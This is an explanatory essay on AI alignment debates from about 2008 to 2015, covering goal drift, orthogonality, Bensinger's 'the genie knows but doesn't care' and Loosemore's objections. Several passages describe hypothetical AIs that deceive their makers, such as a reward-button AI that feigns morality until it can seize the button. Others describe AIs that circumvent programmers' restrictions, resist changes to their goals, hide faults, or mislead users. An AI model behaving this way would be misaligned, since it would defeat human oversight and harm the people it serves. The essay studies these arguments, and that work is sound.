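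Muehlhauser said he did not know what that meant. The goal was stupid by Goertzel's standards, he said, but the machine would be using its own. He thought such a machine was unlikely to decide to change its goal, and cited a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro on drives that most advanced AIs would share.

In March, Goertzel gave a less mystical reason. Working out what to do from explicit goals takes a lot of computation, and a real machine has limited resources, so processes that no explicit goal controls would probably produce part of its behavior. As these processes interacted with the world, the machine might drift away from some goals and toward others. He called a goal stupid if a highly intelligent system, free to revise its top-level goals in light of experience, would be very unlikely to end up with it. He had no rigorous argument that the Mickey Mouse goal was stupid in this sense, but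 said the institute had no rigorous argument that a superintelligence could keep it, either.

This objection is more serious than the remark about the Cosmos. Gandhi refuses the pill because he checks the change against his present values, and Goertzel was asking whether a real AGI could practically run its whole mind that way. He expected the AGI to want something different from what its makers had written down, because of how people would have to build it. He did not say that it would misread its instructions.

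Muehlhauser said he would drop the subject of Mickey Mouse so they could move on, but it came up again in April. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel 2012) discusses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Goertzel thought that intelligence and goals might be independent in theory, but asked "who cares about possibility 'in principle'?" He proposed an "Interdependency Thesis" instead, arguing that in the real world a system's level of intelligence would be closely related to the goals it was likely to have.

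Bostrom had written that a superintelligence that valued only calculating the decimals of pi was just as possible as one that valued human welfare, and probably easier to build. Goertzel saw no evidence for this. He said that calculating pi might not require a superintelligence, so a machine with that goal would probably end up pursuing something less idiotic once connected to the real world. A LessWrong reader found the example unfortunate, because people with no built-in interest in pi happily spend their lives proving things about its digits, inventing faster ways to calculate them and building supercomputers to do it. This shows that pi can hold an intelligent mind's attention, but Goertzel was doubting that a mind could care about pi and nothing else, and these people also eat, make friends and write books.

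The Interdependency Thesis, even if true, leaves open which goals go with high intelligence. Intelligent machines might tend toward curiosity and kindness, or toward gathering resources. Goertzel relied on his plan for raising the AGI to make the kinder result likely, and he called his confidence in that plan an intuition.

They also argued about Bostrom's claim that certain subgoals would help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Goertzel agreed that such subgoals exist but didn't think this showed that AGIs would adopt them. He argued that a "wide range" of goals could be far from all of them, and a carefully engineered AGI might have goals outside that range. He also thought Bostrom was assuming something like natural selection among competing AIs when he inferred that agents would probably pursue these subgoals because they were useful.

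Muehlhauser answered that no competition was necessary. He argued that an intelligent system makes plans, and a good planner will notice if getting more computing power would help with its goal. If its programmers had added rules against such steps, a superhuman AGI would see that it could do better by getting around them. This answers the point about natural selection, since a planner with no rivals can still see the use of a faster computer, but it doesn't address Goertzel's doubts about how wide the range is or whether an AGI would work mainly by planning from explicit goals.

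To avoid the word "intelligence", Muehlhauser described the machine by its "optimization power", its ability to arrange the world according to its preferences. He said such a machine would almost certainly arrange the world in a way people did not want, because human wants are complex and people are still confused about them. Goertzel said that describing the machine this way was like a dog describing a human as an "eating and mating power", which is accurate but leaves out most of what people do. Muehlhauser ended the discussion by referring readers to Bostrom, and to another paper by Omohundro for the view that advanced systems tend to become optimizers.

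In his final reply, Goertzel applied his complaint to himself. He felt sure that OpenCog, properly raised, would turn out benevolent, but could argue only that it *might*. On both sides, he wrote, "reason is far weaker than intuition". He added that people often need only a rough intuition to start a project, but need either an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria to ban someone else's. This describes how societies usually behave, but leaves open whether they should behave that way when the project might kill everyone.

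A commenter raised an engineering objection that neither man had considered. An AI that wants paperclips has no direct access to the number of paperclips in the universe, only to what its sensors report. It might satisfy its goal by putting one paperclip in a box lined with mirrors. If so, programmers would have trouble building even the indifferent machine in the institute's examples, because giving an AI any goal about the real world is difficult. When another reader suggested that publishing a formal description of a paperclip maximizer would be dangerous, the commenter called this a "dog ate my homework" excuse.

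Yudkowsky had recognized the same difficulty in 2005, in his green button example. The difficulty makes the paperclip story less likely to come true as told, but it is not much comfort, since an AI devoted to its box of mirrors might still want to stop people from taking the box away.

### Goals that grow out of experience

Pei Wang, a researcher at Temple University who edited the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, had a more definite theory of why an AI's goals would change. On LessWrong in April 2012, Muehlhauser and Wang (2012) discussed whether researchers should slow down work on AI capabilities until they knew how to make AI safe. Wang thought that nobody could know how to make an AGI safe without first knowing how to build one.

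Wang defined intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system can never consider everything relevant, and it regularly meets situations that its designers did not foresee. It starts with the goals it was given and uses its beliefs to derive others from them. Those beliefs depend on its experience and may be incomplete or wrong, so the new goals do not follow logically from the old ones. The new goals can conflict with one another, and the original goals may stop dominating the system's decisions. Wang thought something similar had happened to people, whose humanity does not follow logically from their biology.

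Suppose a household robot starts with the goal of keeping its battery charged. It learns that its owner usually plugs it in, so it adopts the goal of staying near her, and later of being useful to her. After a few years, most of what it does serves this last goal, and it has no time to check whether each errand still helps keep its battery charged. The mind that wanted a wet sponge in Yudkowsky's 2001 example would drop a subgoal as soon as the subgoal stopped working. Under Wang's theory, the robot could go on helping its owner even after she stopped charging it, but a robot that started out wanting to be helpful could just as well end up hoarding batteries.

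Wang described the design of such a system as "morally neutral". Programmers could give it any initial goals, and two copies with the same design and initial goals could develop very different goals from different experiences. He therefore agreed with the institute that intelligence does not by itself produce good goals. But he expected an AGI's behavior to depend mainly on its education, especially in its early years. He wrote that asking for a design that guaranteed a safe AI was like asking parents to give birth only to a "safe baby" who would never become a criminal. He expected researchers to learn how to educate AGIs mostly by working with young ones, much as many people learn to bring up children.

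Wang did not claim that education would make AGI safe. An AGI's teachers could not control everything that happened to it, and even an AGI with the right goals could do harm out of ignorance in an unfamiliar situation. Fixing its goals, knowledge and resources in advance might guarantee safety, but the result would be an ordinary computer, not an intelligent one. Wang also rejected Muehlhauser and Helm's proposal to make an AI "want what we want" before it outgrew human control, because people rarely agree on anything and it was unclear who would supply the goals.

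Muehlhauser was not sure they disagreed about education, since the extrapolation he favored also began with the AI learning human values. He conceded that Friendly AI looked impossible for the moment, but said hard problems often look that way before someone has the key insight. He also thought people could begin some of the work, such as finding out what humans want, without an AGI to experiment on.

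When Wang said that safety could come only from more research on all related topics, Muehlhauser asked whether he would say the same about research on making bird flu deadlier. Wang answered that nobody yet had the evidence or arguments to ask other researchers to slow down, but he didn't address the comparison.

Muehlhauser distinguished an AGI's instrumental goals, which it pursues as means to other goals, from its final goals, which it pursues for their own sake. He agreed that instrumental goals would change with experience, but quoted Bostrom for the view that an AGI would protect its final goals, much as Gandhi protects his values. He gave the example of a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to play through Super Mario Bros. within 30 minutes. Nobody could predict its exact moves, but he thought people could be fairly confident that it would finish the game.

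This reply assumes that the machine keeps its final goals separate from its other goals and consults them before allowing itself to change. In the machine Wang described, however, the initial goals are only the first of many, and experience produces new goals without any check against the initial ones. By Bostrom's reasoning, an agent has a motive to prevent changes that it foresees, but a system with too little knowledge and too few resources may not foresee them. Wang did not explain why a very advanced AGI that noticed its goals drifting would let them drift. People sometimes avoid company that they think would corrupt them, and an AGI might take similar precautions.

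Wang replied that both sides had made their different beliefs clear and that it would not be efficient to keep trying to convince each other, so neither point got an answer. If he was right about how such systems learn, the institute's argument needs to change, because a system's beliefs would not act only through the goals it already had. Learning what its teachers meant might give a system like Wang's new goals, perhaps including the goal of doing what they meant, though other experiences could remove that goal.

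### Too stupid to be dangerous

Richard Loosemore argued from what a superintelligence would understand, but he did not believe that intelligence creates its own motives. In *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, a post to the SL4 mailing list, Loosemore (2005) described an AI as an intelligence with an underlying motivational system that determines what it feels compelled to do. He said the default motive would be curiosity, since without it the AI "just lies in the crib and dribbles".

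Loosemore's 2012 article, "The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence", appeared on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. It probably responded to a piece in *The New Yorker* that November by the psychologist Gary Marcus. Marcus (2012) wrote that an all-powerful computer "programmed to maximize human pleasure" might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. He compared this to a genie that gives us "what we've asked for, rather than what we truly desire". Loosemore later used Marcus's sentence about the dopamine drip in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* as an example of the error he had in mind.

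Marcus's one sentence about the drip was close to the institute's own work. In their chapter on machine ethics, Muehlhauser and Helm had described much the same outcome for a machine that maximizes pleasure. Marcus also named the institute among the few groups studying the problem, and a LessWrong post, *“Moral Machines” article in the New Yorker links to SI paper*, noted the link. But most of his article was about self-driving cars and robot soldiers, and it didn't explain how the computer would come to choose the drip.

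Loosemore answered that a machine told to maximize human pleasure would not put everyone on a drip, whether or not it could tell the two apart. If it could not, it would also misunderstand many other subtle things about the world, including which end of a weapon to point at its enemies, and a machine that confused "would never have become powerful in the first place". If it could, it would know that nobody meant the drip by the instruction, so it would have no reason to build one.

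The first half works well against stories in which an AI takes over the world because it has misread a sentence. To outwit people, an AI would have to be very good at working out what they mean. Yudkowsky himself had expected absurd blunders to become rarer as intelligence increased, though Muehlhauser and Helm had given grounds for the criticism by describing a literal-minded Golem Genie. The point is weaker against an AI that wins by inventing better machines, since it might be superb at engineering and still not understand well what people enjoy.

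The second half depends on what it means to program a computer to maximize pleasure. If the programmers write the instruction in English and build the machine to do whatever the sentence means, Loosemore is right. The machine would use its understanding of people to decide what to do, and choosing the drip would be a mistake by its own standards. But the programmers might instead write a program that measures activity in certain parts of the brain and picks whichever plan gives the highest total. This machine could know, without any confusion, that everyone would beg it to stop, and it would still choose the drip if the drip scored highest.

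Marcus's phrase fits both machines. Muehlhauser and Helm were mostly thinking of the second, but their remarks about common sense could easily suggest the first. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how people would build a superintelligence and whether a machine that runs on a fixed score could become one, though Loosemore presented his dilemma as a question about what a superintelligence would understand.

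Yudkowsky had answered the second half of Loosemore's dilemma in 2008, before Loosemore wrote it, by arguing that the code is the AI. This gives programmers reason not to expect good sense from a machine unless they build it in, but it doesn't show that they would fail to build it in. In the best-known reply to Loosemore himself, a 2013 post, Bensinger quotes the dilemma and denies that a machine that understood the instruction would have to follow it.

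## What did the 2013 essay argue?

Rob Bensinger posted *The genie knows, but doesn’t care* (Bensinger, 2013) on LessWrong on September 6, 2013. A commenter who agreed with him said he was not affiliated with MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute. Bensinger presented the post as a follow-up to Yudkowsky's blog essays on wishes, knowledge and the ghost in the machine, and quoted Loosemore's argument that an AI too confused to understand an order would never become powerful. Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would understand its orders, but denied that this would help its programmers, because they would have to finish their work before it understood anything.

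### The explanation left over

The post opens with a narrator who summons a superintelligence and wishes for it to fulfill their values. Afterwards, the narrator sits in a heap of ashes and tries to work out what happened. If the AI was too stupid to understand the wish or too weak to grant it, it was not a superintelligence. If it hated the narrator, somebody must have built it to hate, because "chaos predicts indifference", and nobody had done so. Since none of these explanations works, the narrator decides that the story is impossible and the world is safe.

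On this reasoning, programmers need only tell an AI to be friendly. If the AI can't understand the instruction, it is too stupid to hurt anyone, and if it does understand, programmers can easily design it to obey.

The narrator never considers an AI that is intelligent, powerful and free of hatred but doesn't care what the narrator meant, despite having just used indifference as a reason to rule out hatred. Yudkowsky's resentful djinn and uncomprehending golem had also left out this possibility. Bensinger thought readers overlooked it because genies in fiction are nearly always malicious or incompetent. He argued that a real wish machine, if it listened to people at all, would respond in whatever way best suited its own values.

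This shows that the narrator's list was incomplete, but not that an indifferent AI is likely. Programmers might still find it easy to build an AI that cares what they meant, and most of the post explains why Bensinger thought they wouldn't.

### Three ways to aim an AI

Bensinger compared three ways of getting an AI to want what people want:

- Work out how meaning works in general, and program the AI to follow the real meaning of its instructions. Then tell it to satisfy people's preferences, and wait until it is intelligent enough to discover what they are.
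- Work out how preferences work in general, and program the AI directly to discover and satisfy human ones.
- Work out what humans prefer, and write those preferences into the AI.

Programming an AI to discover people's preferences is a form of what Bostrom called "indirect normativity". As MIRI explained the term, such an AI works out the right thing to do, for example by modeling how people decide and then idealizing the process, instead of receiving a list of good ideas from its programmers. Bensinger called the plan of giving the AI instructions "indirect *indirect* normativity", because the AI would first have to interpret a sentence and then look for the preferences it refers to. He thought Loosemore's argument suggested this plan, and gave seven objections to treating it as an easy solution.

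Four of the essay's points concern how hard the problem of meaning might be. There may be no single problem to solve, because the brain might encode different kinds of content in ten thousand different ways. A general theory of meaning might also require a theory of preference. To interpret "help my brother" in every situation, for instance, a machine has to know when help becomes interference, which depends on what the brother values. Even if the two problems are separate, meaning might be the harder one, since language evolved more recently than values and may vary more between people and cultures. And even if meaning is easier than preference, it could still be extraordinarily difficult, because nobody can reduce the meaning of ordinary sentences to a simple set of conditions.

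Each of these objections is a fallback in case the one before it fails, and each is only a claim about what may be so. Bensinger acknowledged that he had not shown preference to be the better problem to work on. He argued that nobody had solved the problem of meaning and that it wasn't obviously the right target. The four objections support that modest conclusion. They are less convincing as reasons to expect that machines will have trouble with language, since a child learns to understand requests without anyone having a theory of meaning, and a machine might learn in a similar way. But the plan also needs the AI to *follow* the requests it understands, and learning a language doesn't ensure that it will.

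Two more objections concern the order of events. The programmers can't begin by telling the AI to understand what their sentences really mean, because it may not yet understand that instruction. They also can't ask a superintelligence what code to use to build it. Both objections apply equally to an AI that discovers people's preferences, so they don't favor either plan. Bensinger found that the second objection caused particular confusion, and spent most of the latter half of the post on it.

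The remaining objection is that an AI could understand an instruction and still carry it out badly. Bensinger wrote that the "do" in "do what you're told" leaves a lot of room for dangerous mistakes. People who answer a request responsibly consider goals the speaker hasn't mentioned, and an AI that doesn't already care about human values might misjudge those goals or weigh them wrongly. For this he cited Yudkowsky's 2012 argument about machines that only give advice.

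### A machine that only makes suggestions

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute. He complained that it had neglected the difference between an "agent", which acts, and a "tool" like Google Maps, which shows users a route and lets them decide whether to take it. Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (Yudkowsky, 2012), with contributions from Muehlhauser and Shulman.

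Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a short program that builds a utility function from what the user types, predicts and scores the outcome of every possible action, and reports the highest-scoring action with an explanation of its consequences. Yudkowsky replied that the sketch had four "magical" components, meaning parts that nobody had explained how to build: one that understands what the user wants, one that models the world, one that finds a good plan without checking every possibility, and one that explains the plan. The first contains Bensinger's whole problem of meaning in a single line of the program, which Karnofsky described as a human-quality function for understanding what the speaker wants.

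Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to show why planning is hard even when prediction is easy. Anyone can work out exactly where a given series of moves will leave the cube. But it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a computer method that solves every position in 20 or fewer. An AI working on harder problems would also have to settle for a good answer instead of the best one. Its answer would depend on which solutions were easy for it to invent, as well as on what the user wanted.

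The user might not be able to check that answer. Deep Blue can advise moving a pawn, but its reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a machine recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, people may have to take its word for how the protein folds. The programmers might then decide to reward the machine for making itself understood, and Yudkowsky described what could go wrong with different ways of scoring its answers:

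- If the score depends on how accurate the user's beliefs are, a sick person who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease might hear that they will certainly die soon. The machine predicts that they will kill themselves on hearing this. The disease is then gone, at no cost, and the prediction was accurate.
- If the score depends on how good the result is, the machine might tell the user something false that leads them to bring about what it counts as a good result.
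- If the score depends on the user's happiness, the machine has a reason to persuade them to take drugs.

He adapted the case of the sick person from a reader's comment. He did not think any one of these failures was certain, and he accepted that a machine of this kind might turn out to be the best design. He objected that "Just make suggestions" sounds safe only because people fill in the details themselves. To a programmer, the phrase is "just more English" that someone still has to turn into a calculation.

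Bensinger could use these examples because each machine does, in some sense, what its programmers told it to do. But the examples work best against an AI that follows only the literal words of a request. A sick person who asks for a cheap cure means one they will survive, so an AI that followed the meaning of the request would reject the fatal answer. Bensinger's plan based on meaning was for this second kind of AI. The objection therefore depends on his earlier suggestion that a theory of meaning would have to include much of a theory of preference. If it does, programmers who get an AI to follow the full meaning of a request have already done most of the work of getting it to respect what people value.

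### The map and the utility function

Bensinger then discussed a reader's reply that resembled Loosemore's. The reader argued that a superintelligence that makes paperclips must know that its owner wanted them made without killing anyone. The reader concluded that the programmers could solve the problem by telling it to make paperclips in the way they meant.

Bensinger accepted that the AI would know what its makers meant, and wrote that a genie should understand a wish better than the person who made it. But he argued that superintelligence implies only that the genie's "map can compass your true values". On LessWrong, "map" commonly means what a mind believes about the world. A complete map of someone's values does not mean that the genie's utility function refers to those values, or to the true meaning of its orders. In the formula introduced earlier, the map belongs to P, the AI's estimates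 of what will happen, and the values would have to be in U, its scores for outcomes.

In the comments he added that it is relatively easy to get an AI to care about something, and hard to get it to care about the right thing. He thought the phrase "working as intended" hid the difficulty, because an AI's code can differ both from what its programmers want and from their stated design objectives. The owner of a paperclip factory may want a profitable business in a world worth living in. The stated objective may be to produce more paperclips for sale, and the code may count objects that match a stored shape. An AI that fills a warehouse with tiny wire loops nobody would buy is following the code, but it is not meeting the objective or doing what the owner wants. It could correctly describe the owner's wishes, the objective and the code, and still act on the code.

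But the reader had also proposed a remedy, programming the AI to do what the programmers meant. Bensinger couldn't answer that by repeating that knowledge and values are different, because the proposal was to connect them. Instead, he addressed when someone would have to make the connection.

### The seed is not the superintelligence

Bensinger thought the critical mistake was to treat the program that people write and the superintelligence it becomes as one thing. Like Yudkowsky, he expected people to begin with a seed AI. The superintelligence might understand human values perfectly, but the people who write the seed do not, and neither does the seed. His argument can be set out in order:

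1. Programmers write the seed's utility function while they have only an imperfect understanding of value and meaning.
2. The seed rewrites itself in whatever way that function favors.
3. Eventually it becomes a superintelligence that fully understands what the programmers meant.
4. The function from step 1 still determines what the superintelligence does with that understanding.

Bensinger argued that programmers can't use a superintelligence's understanding of what they meant to design the seed AI, because that understanding will exist only after the seed has grown into a superintelligence.

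Bensinger argued that programmers could not avoid this problem by postponing the choice of goals. They could tell the seed to drop its original values and become Friendly once it was intelligent enough to understand Friendliness, but they would have to write that instruction in code too. He spelled the key phrase "frend-lee-ness thee-ree" to show how little it would convey to a program that had only the sounds and did not already know what the words referred to. The programmers would have to give the seed criteria for recognizing Friendliness, and he wrote that "we lose the world" if one of those criteria is slightly wrong.

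As an invented example, suppose the programmers write: "When you can predict 99% of people's moral judgments, adopt the set of values that fits those judgments best." The first half works because the AI can test its own predictions, but the programmers chose the rule in the second half before they knew enough. Many people judge that a stranger's suffering matters less if it happens far away. This could be part of what they value, or it could be a mistake they would want corrected. The best-fitting values will preserve that judgment in either case. The superintelligence may know that the programmers would have called it a mistake, but their rule doesn't require it to use that knowledge.

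Bensinger described several abilities an unFriendly superintelligence would have and explained why none of them would save its makers. It could solve the theory of Friendliness, but its makers would have needed the solution earlier, to pick the right goal from all the possible ones. It could rewrite itself to be Friendly, but its goals would give it no reason to. It could simulate its programmers well enough to know that they would wish they had written the seed differently, but it would not care and would carry on turning the energy of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, into paperclips.

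He wrote in his summary that people can't pass the *entire* buck to the AI, but he allowed in the post that they could hand over most problems once they had a Friendly AI. In the comments he described a dilemma about getting help from an AGI before then. People could safely consult one of low intelligence, but it might not be able to find the right answer. A highly intelligent one would be more useful but also more dangerous.

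The dilemma is less serious if an AI could be intelligent enough to help with the theory and still weak enough for people to correct. The programmers could then use what it found to improve its successor's goals, and repeat this several times. They would have a series of moments at step 1 instead of a single one, and would know more at each. Bensinger's argument is strongest if the seed passes through this middle range quickly, or if it learns to hide its faults there. He relied on MIRI's other work for the claim of a fast takeoff and did not argue for it in the post.

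### If someone found the right code

Bensinger allowed that an AI might be made to care about what its programmers meant. But he argued that if people discovered the specific lines of code that made an AI care perfectly about their true intentions, so that it reliably changed itself to fit them better, they would have solved the theory of Friendliness. Further Friendliness research would be unnecessary for that reason.

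This concession means that someone who proposes programming the AI to do what people mean is, on Bensinger's account, naming a goal of Friendly AI research rather than making a logical error. Yudkowsky had pursued that goal in 2001, when he wanted an AI to treat its own code as a flawed attempt to carry out its programmers' intentions. The critic and Bensinger could agree on everything in the post up to this point and differ only on how hard it would be to program an AI to do what people mean.

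Calling the code a solution to Friendliness doesn't show that it is hard to find. A critic could reply that Friendliness must then be easier than MIRI thinks. To show that the code is hard to find, Bensinger had his objections about meaning and his argument about timing. The timing argument shows that people have to write the code without a superintelligence's help, but that is true of everything else they have invented. He also set a demanding standard, an AI that cares *perfectly*. Whether a rougher kind of caring would be enough depends on how much damage small errors do, and he took his answer to that from MIRI.

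### Why the order of discoveries matters

In the summary, Bensinger calls the problem urgent "given the five theses", if people are likely to learn how to make a decent artificial programmer before an excellent artificial ethicist. The theses come from a May 2013 post in which MIRI summed up its strategic views. MIRI said at the start of the post that it worried less about bad people building AI than about nobody knowing how to build a self-modifying AI with known, stable preferences.

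MIRI described the theses as answers to purely factual questions. Besides orthogonality and the complexity and fragility of human values, they include the intelligence explosion and the claim that most final goals lead to some of the same instrumental goals, such as getting matter and energy. In Bensinger's argument, orthogonality means an indifferent genie could exist, and the shared instrumental goals make its indifference dangerous. Because human values are complex and fragile, programmers who get the genie's values nearly right may still lose almost everything, and the intelligence explosion leaves them little time to notice the error.

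MIRI drew two further conclusions from the theses. The first was that giving an AI an assortment of nice-sounding goals would end badly, so programmers needed indirect normativity. If they got this right, the result would depend less on who they were, and a project whose researchers were 20% kinder might do no better than its rival. The second was that Friendliness would take a large but limited amount of extra work. Much of that work would go into keeping the AI's goals the same while it changed itself a billion times. If each change independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the goals, they would have only about a 37% chance of surviving every change. Raising that to 99% would require the risk per change to be about a hundred times smaller. An AI that rewrote itself by trial and error might begin an intelligence explosion without being nearly that reliable.

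MIRI admitted that researchers couldn't yet describe how to do these things even with infinite computing power. It wanted them to start early and a careful project to have some advantage over less careful ones. The post gives each thesis a paragraph and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments, so Bensinger's claim of urgency depends on the arguments in those other works.

He gave three reasons of his own for expecting AGI to arrive before a theory of Friendliness. Far more people were working on AGI, and they might never all realize at the same time that they should switch. Intelligence also helps with nearly every goal and Friendliness with hardly any, so shortsighted people would have more reason to build intelligence, and a slightly defective attempt at Friendly AI would be more likely to keep its intelligence than its Friendliness.

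Bensinger's last reason was that people can approach intelligence in small steps. An AI that is slightly better than people at improving AI can use each gain to make the next one. If every round makes it 10% more efficient, it will be about 6.7 times as efficient after 20 rounds, even if the early work was clumsy. Failed predictions also correct a reasoning machine. Bensinger saw no comparable way to reward a machine for increasingly correct answers to ethical dilemmas. He wrote that a half-good being that edited its own morality was at least as likely to move toward 40% goodness as toward 60%.

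That last claim fits awkwardly with the institute's example of Gandhi, who refuses a pill that would change his values. By the same reasoning, a half-good AI should try to stay exactly as good as it is, though it might still drift through changes whose effects it failed to predict. Bensinger needed to show only that the AI has no reason to improve, which is true in either case.

The 2013 essay argued that an intelligence explosion requires only a machine that can program good programmers. People can already write software, but nobody can work out exactly what humanity would want on reflection. The essay also argued that most humans given unlimited power would be unFriendly without intending it. A seed AI could therefore be skilled enough to start improving itself but have no more moral insight than its programmers.

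### What was new in 2013

Most of these ideas were old. The AI that answered "So what?" in 2001 knew that it was not doing what its programmer meant, and Yudkowsky had been saying since 2006 that the code is the AI. Bensinger gave the argument a slogan in the post's title. The slogan mentions the AI's knowledge first, so it is hard to mistake for a warning about machines that take orders too literally.

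Earlier versions of the argument were easier to mistake for a claim that the AI would misunderstand its makers. The device in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* had no mind, and the AI of 2001 discovered its error only when the programmer protested. Muehlhauser and Helm's literal-minded genie could seem unable to understand a vague wish. Bensinger conceded to the critics that the genie could understand it. He could then accept Loosemore's claim that a dangerous AI would know what people meant by pleasure, and dispute only what it would do with that knowledge.

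Bensinger also relied much more than Yudkowsky had on the distinction between a seed AI and a superintelligence. Yudkowsky had distinguished a young AI from a mature one in 2001, but mainly to plan its education. Bensinger used the distinction to explain how a brilliant machine could have a foolish goal, because the goal dates from a time when neither the machine nor its makers knew better.

The essay still allows for some misunderstanding. Bensinger warned that a seed AI might not understand the instructions meant to guide it, and that an AI without human values might "misunderstand (or misvalue)" the unspoken part of a request. His slogan describes the superintelligence that the seed eventually becomes. The seed itself may not know what its makers meant, and they may not yet be able to tell it.

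## Did the 2013 essay answer its critics?

Bensinger's post drew nearly 500 comments on LessWrong, some of them from Loosemore, whose argument Bensinger had attacked. The post is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a machine would do what its makers meant just because it understood them. But its most persistent critics mostly argued that the machine it described would never become powerful, or that people would build a different kind of machine, and Bensinger says much less about either possibility.

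### What "programmed to make people happy" means

Loosemore told the other commenters that he objected to an imaginary AI that could outwit the whole human race, yet thought it could "make humans happy" by doing something every human begged it not to do. Someone replied that this AI was not being stupid, because the drip would make people happy. In this person's view, people would object because they cared about more than happiness, and the AI would know that too, but it was not programmed to care.

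Bensinger added that the programmers could not fix this by writing their hopes in a source code comment, because nobody would have programmed the AI to follow the comment.

Loosemore restated his case using the example of an AI whose "goal code" was supposed to make people happy but leads it to do something they hate. Another commenter pointed out that this could describe two different machines. The first stores the goal of making people happy outside the code and uses the code as its current method of achieving it. This machine will fix the code when it notices the mismatch, and the commenter thought nobody at MIRI would disagree. In the second machine, the goal exists only in the code, so if the code is wrong, the machine has a different goal from the one its makers intended. It can know how the mistake happened without wanting to undo it. In the terms of the 2001 document, the code is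 a subgoal for the first machine and a supergoal for the second.

Loosemore said he was accepting the terms of other people's scenarios, in which the AI sincerely pursues its original goal. A reader replied that discussing an AI that already had the right goal was of little use, since the difficulty was in giving it that goal. That reply is fair, but MIRI had encouraged Loosemore's reading. In a MIRI FAQ that Loosemore later quoted, Muehlhauser described a machine "successfully designed with motivations of benevolence towards humanity" that might rewire people to be happiest sitting in jars. A machine that was benevolent in the ordinary sense would give some weight to people's objections to being rewired. Even a commenter who disputed Loosemore's argument disliked the use of "benevolence" to mean merely maximizing happiness.

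### The Doctrine of Logical Infallibility

Loosemore developed his objection in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, a paper for a symposium at Stanford in March 2014. He argued that the disaster scenarios assume a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which an AI that has reached a conclusion cannot consider that its reasoning may be wrong, even when it has strong evidence of an error.

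A superintelligence would know that it makes mistakes. Loosemore listed some reasons: its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, its probabilities may be wrong, and it has to cut searches short when it runs out of time or memory. Such an AI would have to believe that it was fallible and act as though it wasn't. Loosemore thought no coherent machine could tolerate this contradiction. He predicted that the AI would notice the flaw and redesign itself, and that the new design would be safer.

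To show that his opponents assume the doctrine, he imagined the programmers telling the AI that the drip plan results from a design error. In the 2014 paper, the scenario requires the AI to answer "I don't care." In a longer version posted to LessWrong by May 2015, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, the AI adds that it doesn't care *because* its conclusions are correct. Bensinger's genie could give the first answer without needing the added reason. It can agree that its makers made an error and still have no goal of correcting it for their sake.

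A commenter on the 2015 version made this reply using two invented definitions of benevolence, B001 and B002. In the example, the programmers have told the AI to maximize B001, but they mean B002 by benevolence. The AI can correctly discover this, but the commenter asked why a machine programmed to maximize B001 would change itself to maximize B002. Loosemore answered that this only repeated the standard position his paper had set out to refute.

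The AI in this example believes that a certain plan will maximize B001 and that its makers would have preferred B002. The makers' protests support the second belief, which the AI already holds, and don't count against the first, so it has no contradiction to tolerate. Another participant suggested that Loosemore was really describing *goal* infallibility, since the AI could accept that any of its beliefs might be wrong and still never ask whether its goal was mistaken.

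Loosemore's charge does hold against an AI whose goal is to do what its makers meant by happiness. If that AI concludes that its makers meant the drip, and they all protest that they didn't, it has excellent evidence that it is wrong. Ignoring this evidence would be an error by its own standards, and an AI that often made such errors would be bad at many other things.

Someone noticed that Loosemore seemed to have two versions of the doctrine. In one, the AI does something foolish because it thinks it is correct. In the other, it sees that the action is foolish, but its programming makes it go ahead. Loosemore saw no important difference, and said he had meant something close to the second. But only the first requires a false belief. People who use contraception know that sex evolved because it led to reproduction. As a commenter had pointed out in 2013, having different goals from the process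 that designed us doesn't make us stupid or incoherent.

### Would the fault show itself early?

Loosemore also had an argument that doesn't depend on a contradiction. If an AI ignores overwhelming evidence about the drip, he argued, this is probably not the only time it has done so. More likely "it spent its entire childhood pulling the same kind of stunt", and so never became superintelligent. In the 2015 discussion he agreed that certain kinds of planning system would behave as MIRI feared, but he thought they would always be too incompetent to become dangerous.

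This would be true of an AI that could not correct its beliefs. But an AI that disregards only its makers' wishes might still be excellent at physics, engineering and predicting what people will do. Its indifference would limit its abilities only if the makers noticed and stopped developing it.

In the 2013 comments, Alexander Kruel, a blogger who often criticized MIRI's arguments, explained why he thought they would notice. He argued that each generation of software is better than the last at understanding what people mean and doing it, because products that do this badly don't survive research or the market. He asked at what point these improvements would produce software that was superhuman at understanding people but catastrophically worse than all its predecessors at doing what people wanted.

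One commenter compared the AI to a program that moves a tennis racket. The program calculates the ball's path perfectly, but one wrong instruction makes it always move the racket out of the way, so better calculation would make it better at missing. Another commenter had used an evolutionary algorithm, which improves programs by trial and selection, to write an image converter. The result performed a third better but ignored one color channel. These examples show that a program can be good at the wrong task. They also give Kruel some support, since anyone watching the racket or looking at the picture would see the fault.

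Kruel made a related argument about a robot sent to study at a university. If its designers couldn't foresee that it would strangle a student who blocked the corridor, he argued, they probably couldn't foresee and prevent the many ways it might damage itself. Bensinger replied that the two kinds of mistake get different feedback. A machine with false beliefs fails at what it is trying to do, which gives it a reason to improve, but having the wrong values doesn't make it fail in this way. This reply leaves out feedback from the designers, who would object to the robot killing a student at least as much as to it damaging itself.

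Yudkowsky's comment on the post was about what happens when designers rely on such corrections. He was worried by how many flawed designs would seem to work while the AI was less capable than people. His example was an AI that gets its reward when someone presses a button:

- While the AI can't outwit its makers, it earns button presses by doing what they like.
- As it approaches their level, it has a reason to tell them that the presses have taught it to be moral, just as their theory predicted.
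- Once it is far more capable than they are, it turns all available matter into circuitry for its reward button.

Kruel thought that an AI with bad goals would at first not be intelligent enough to hide them. Another commenter answered that looking friendly doesn't require human-level intelligence, and that an AI could do it by accident. An AI that has never had a chance to seize the button has nothing to hide, so its makers can learn little from its good behavior about what it would do if it had the chance.

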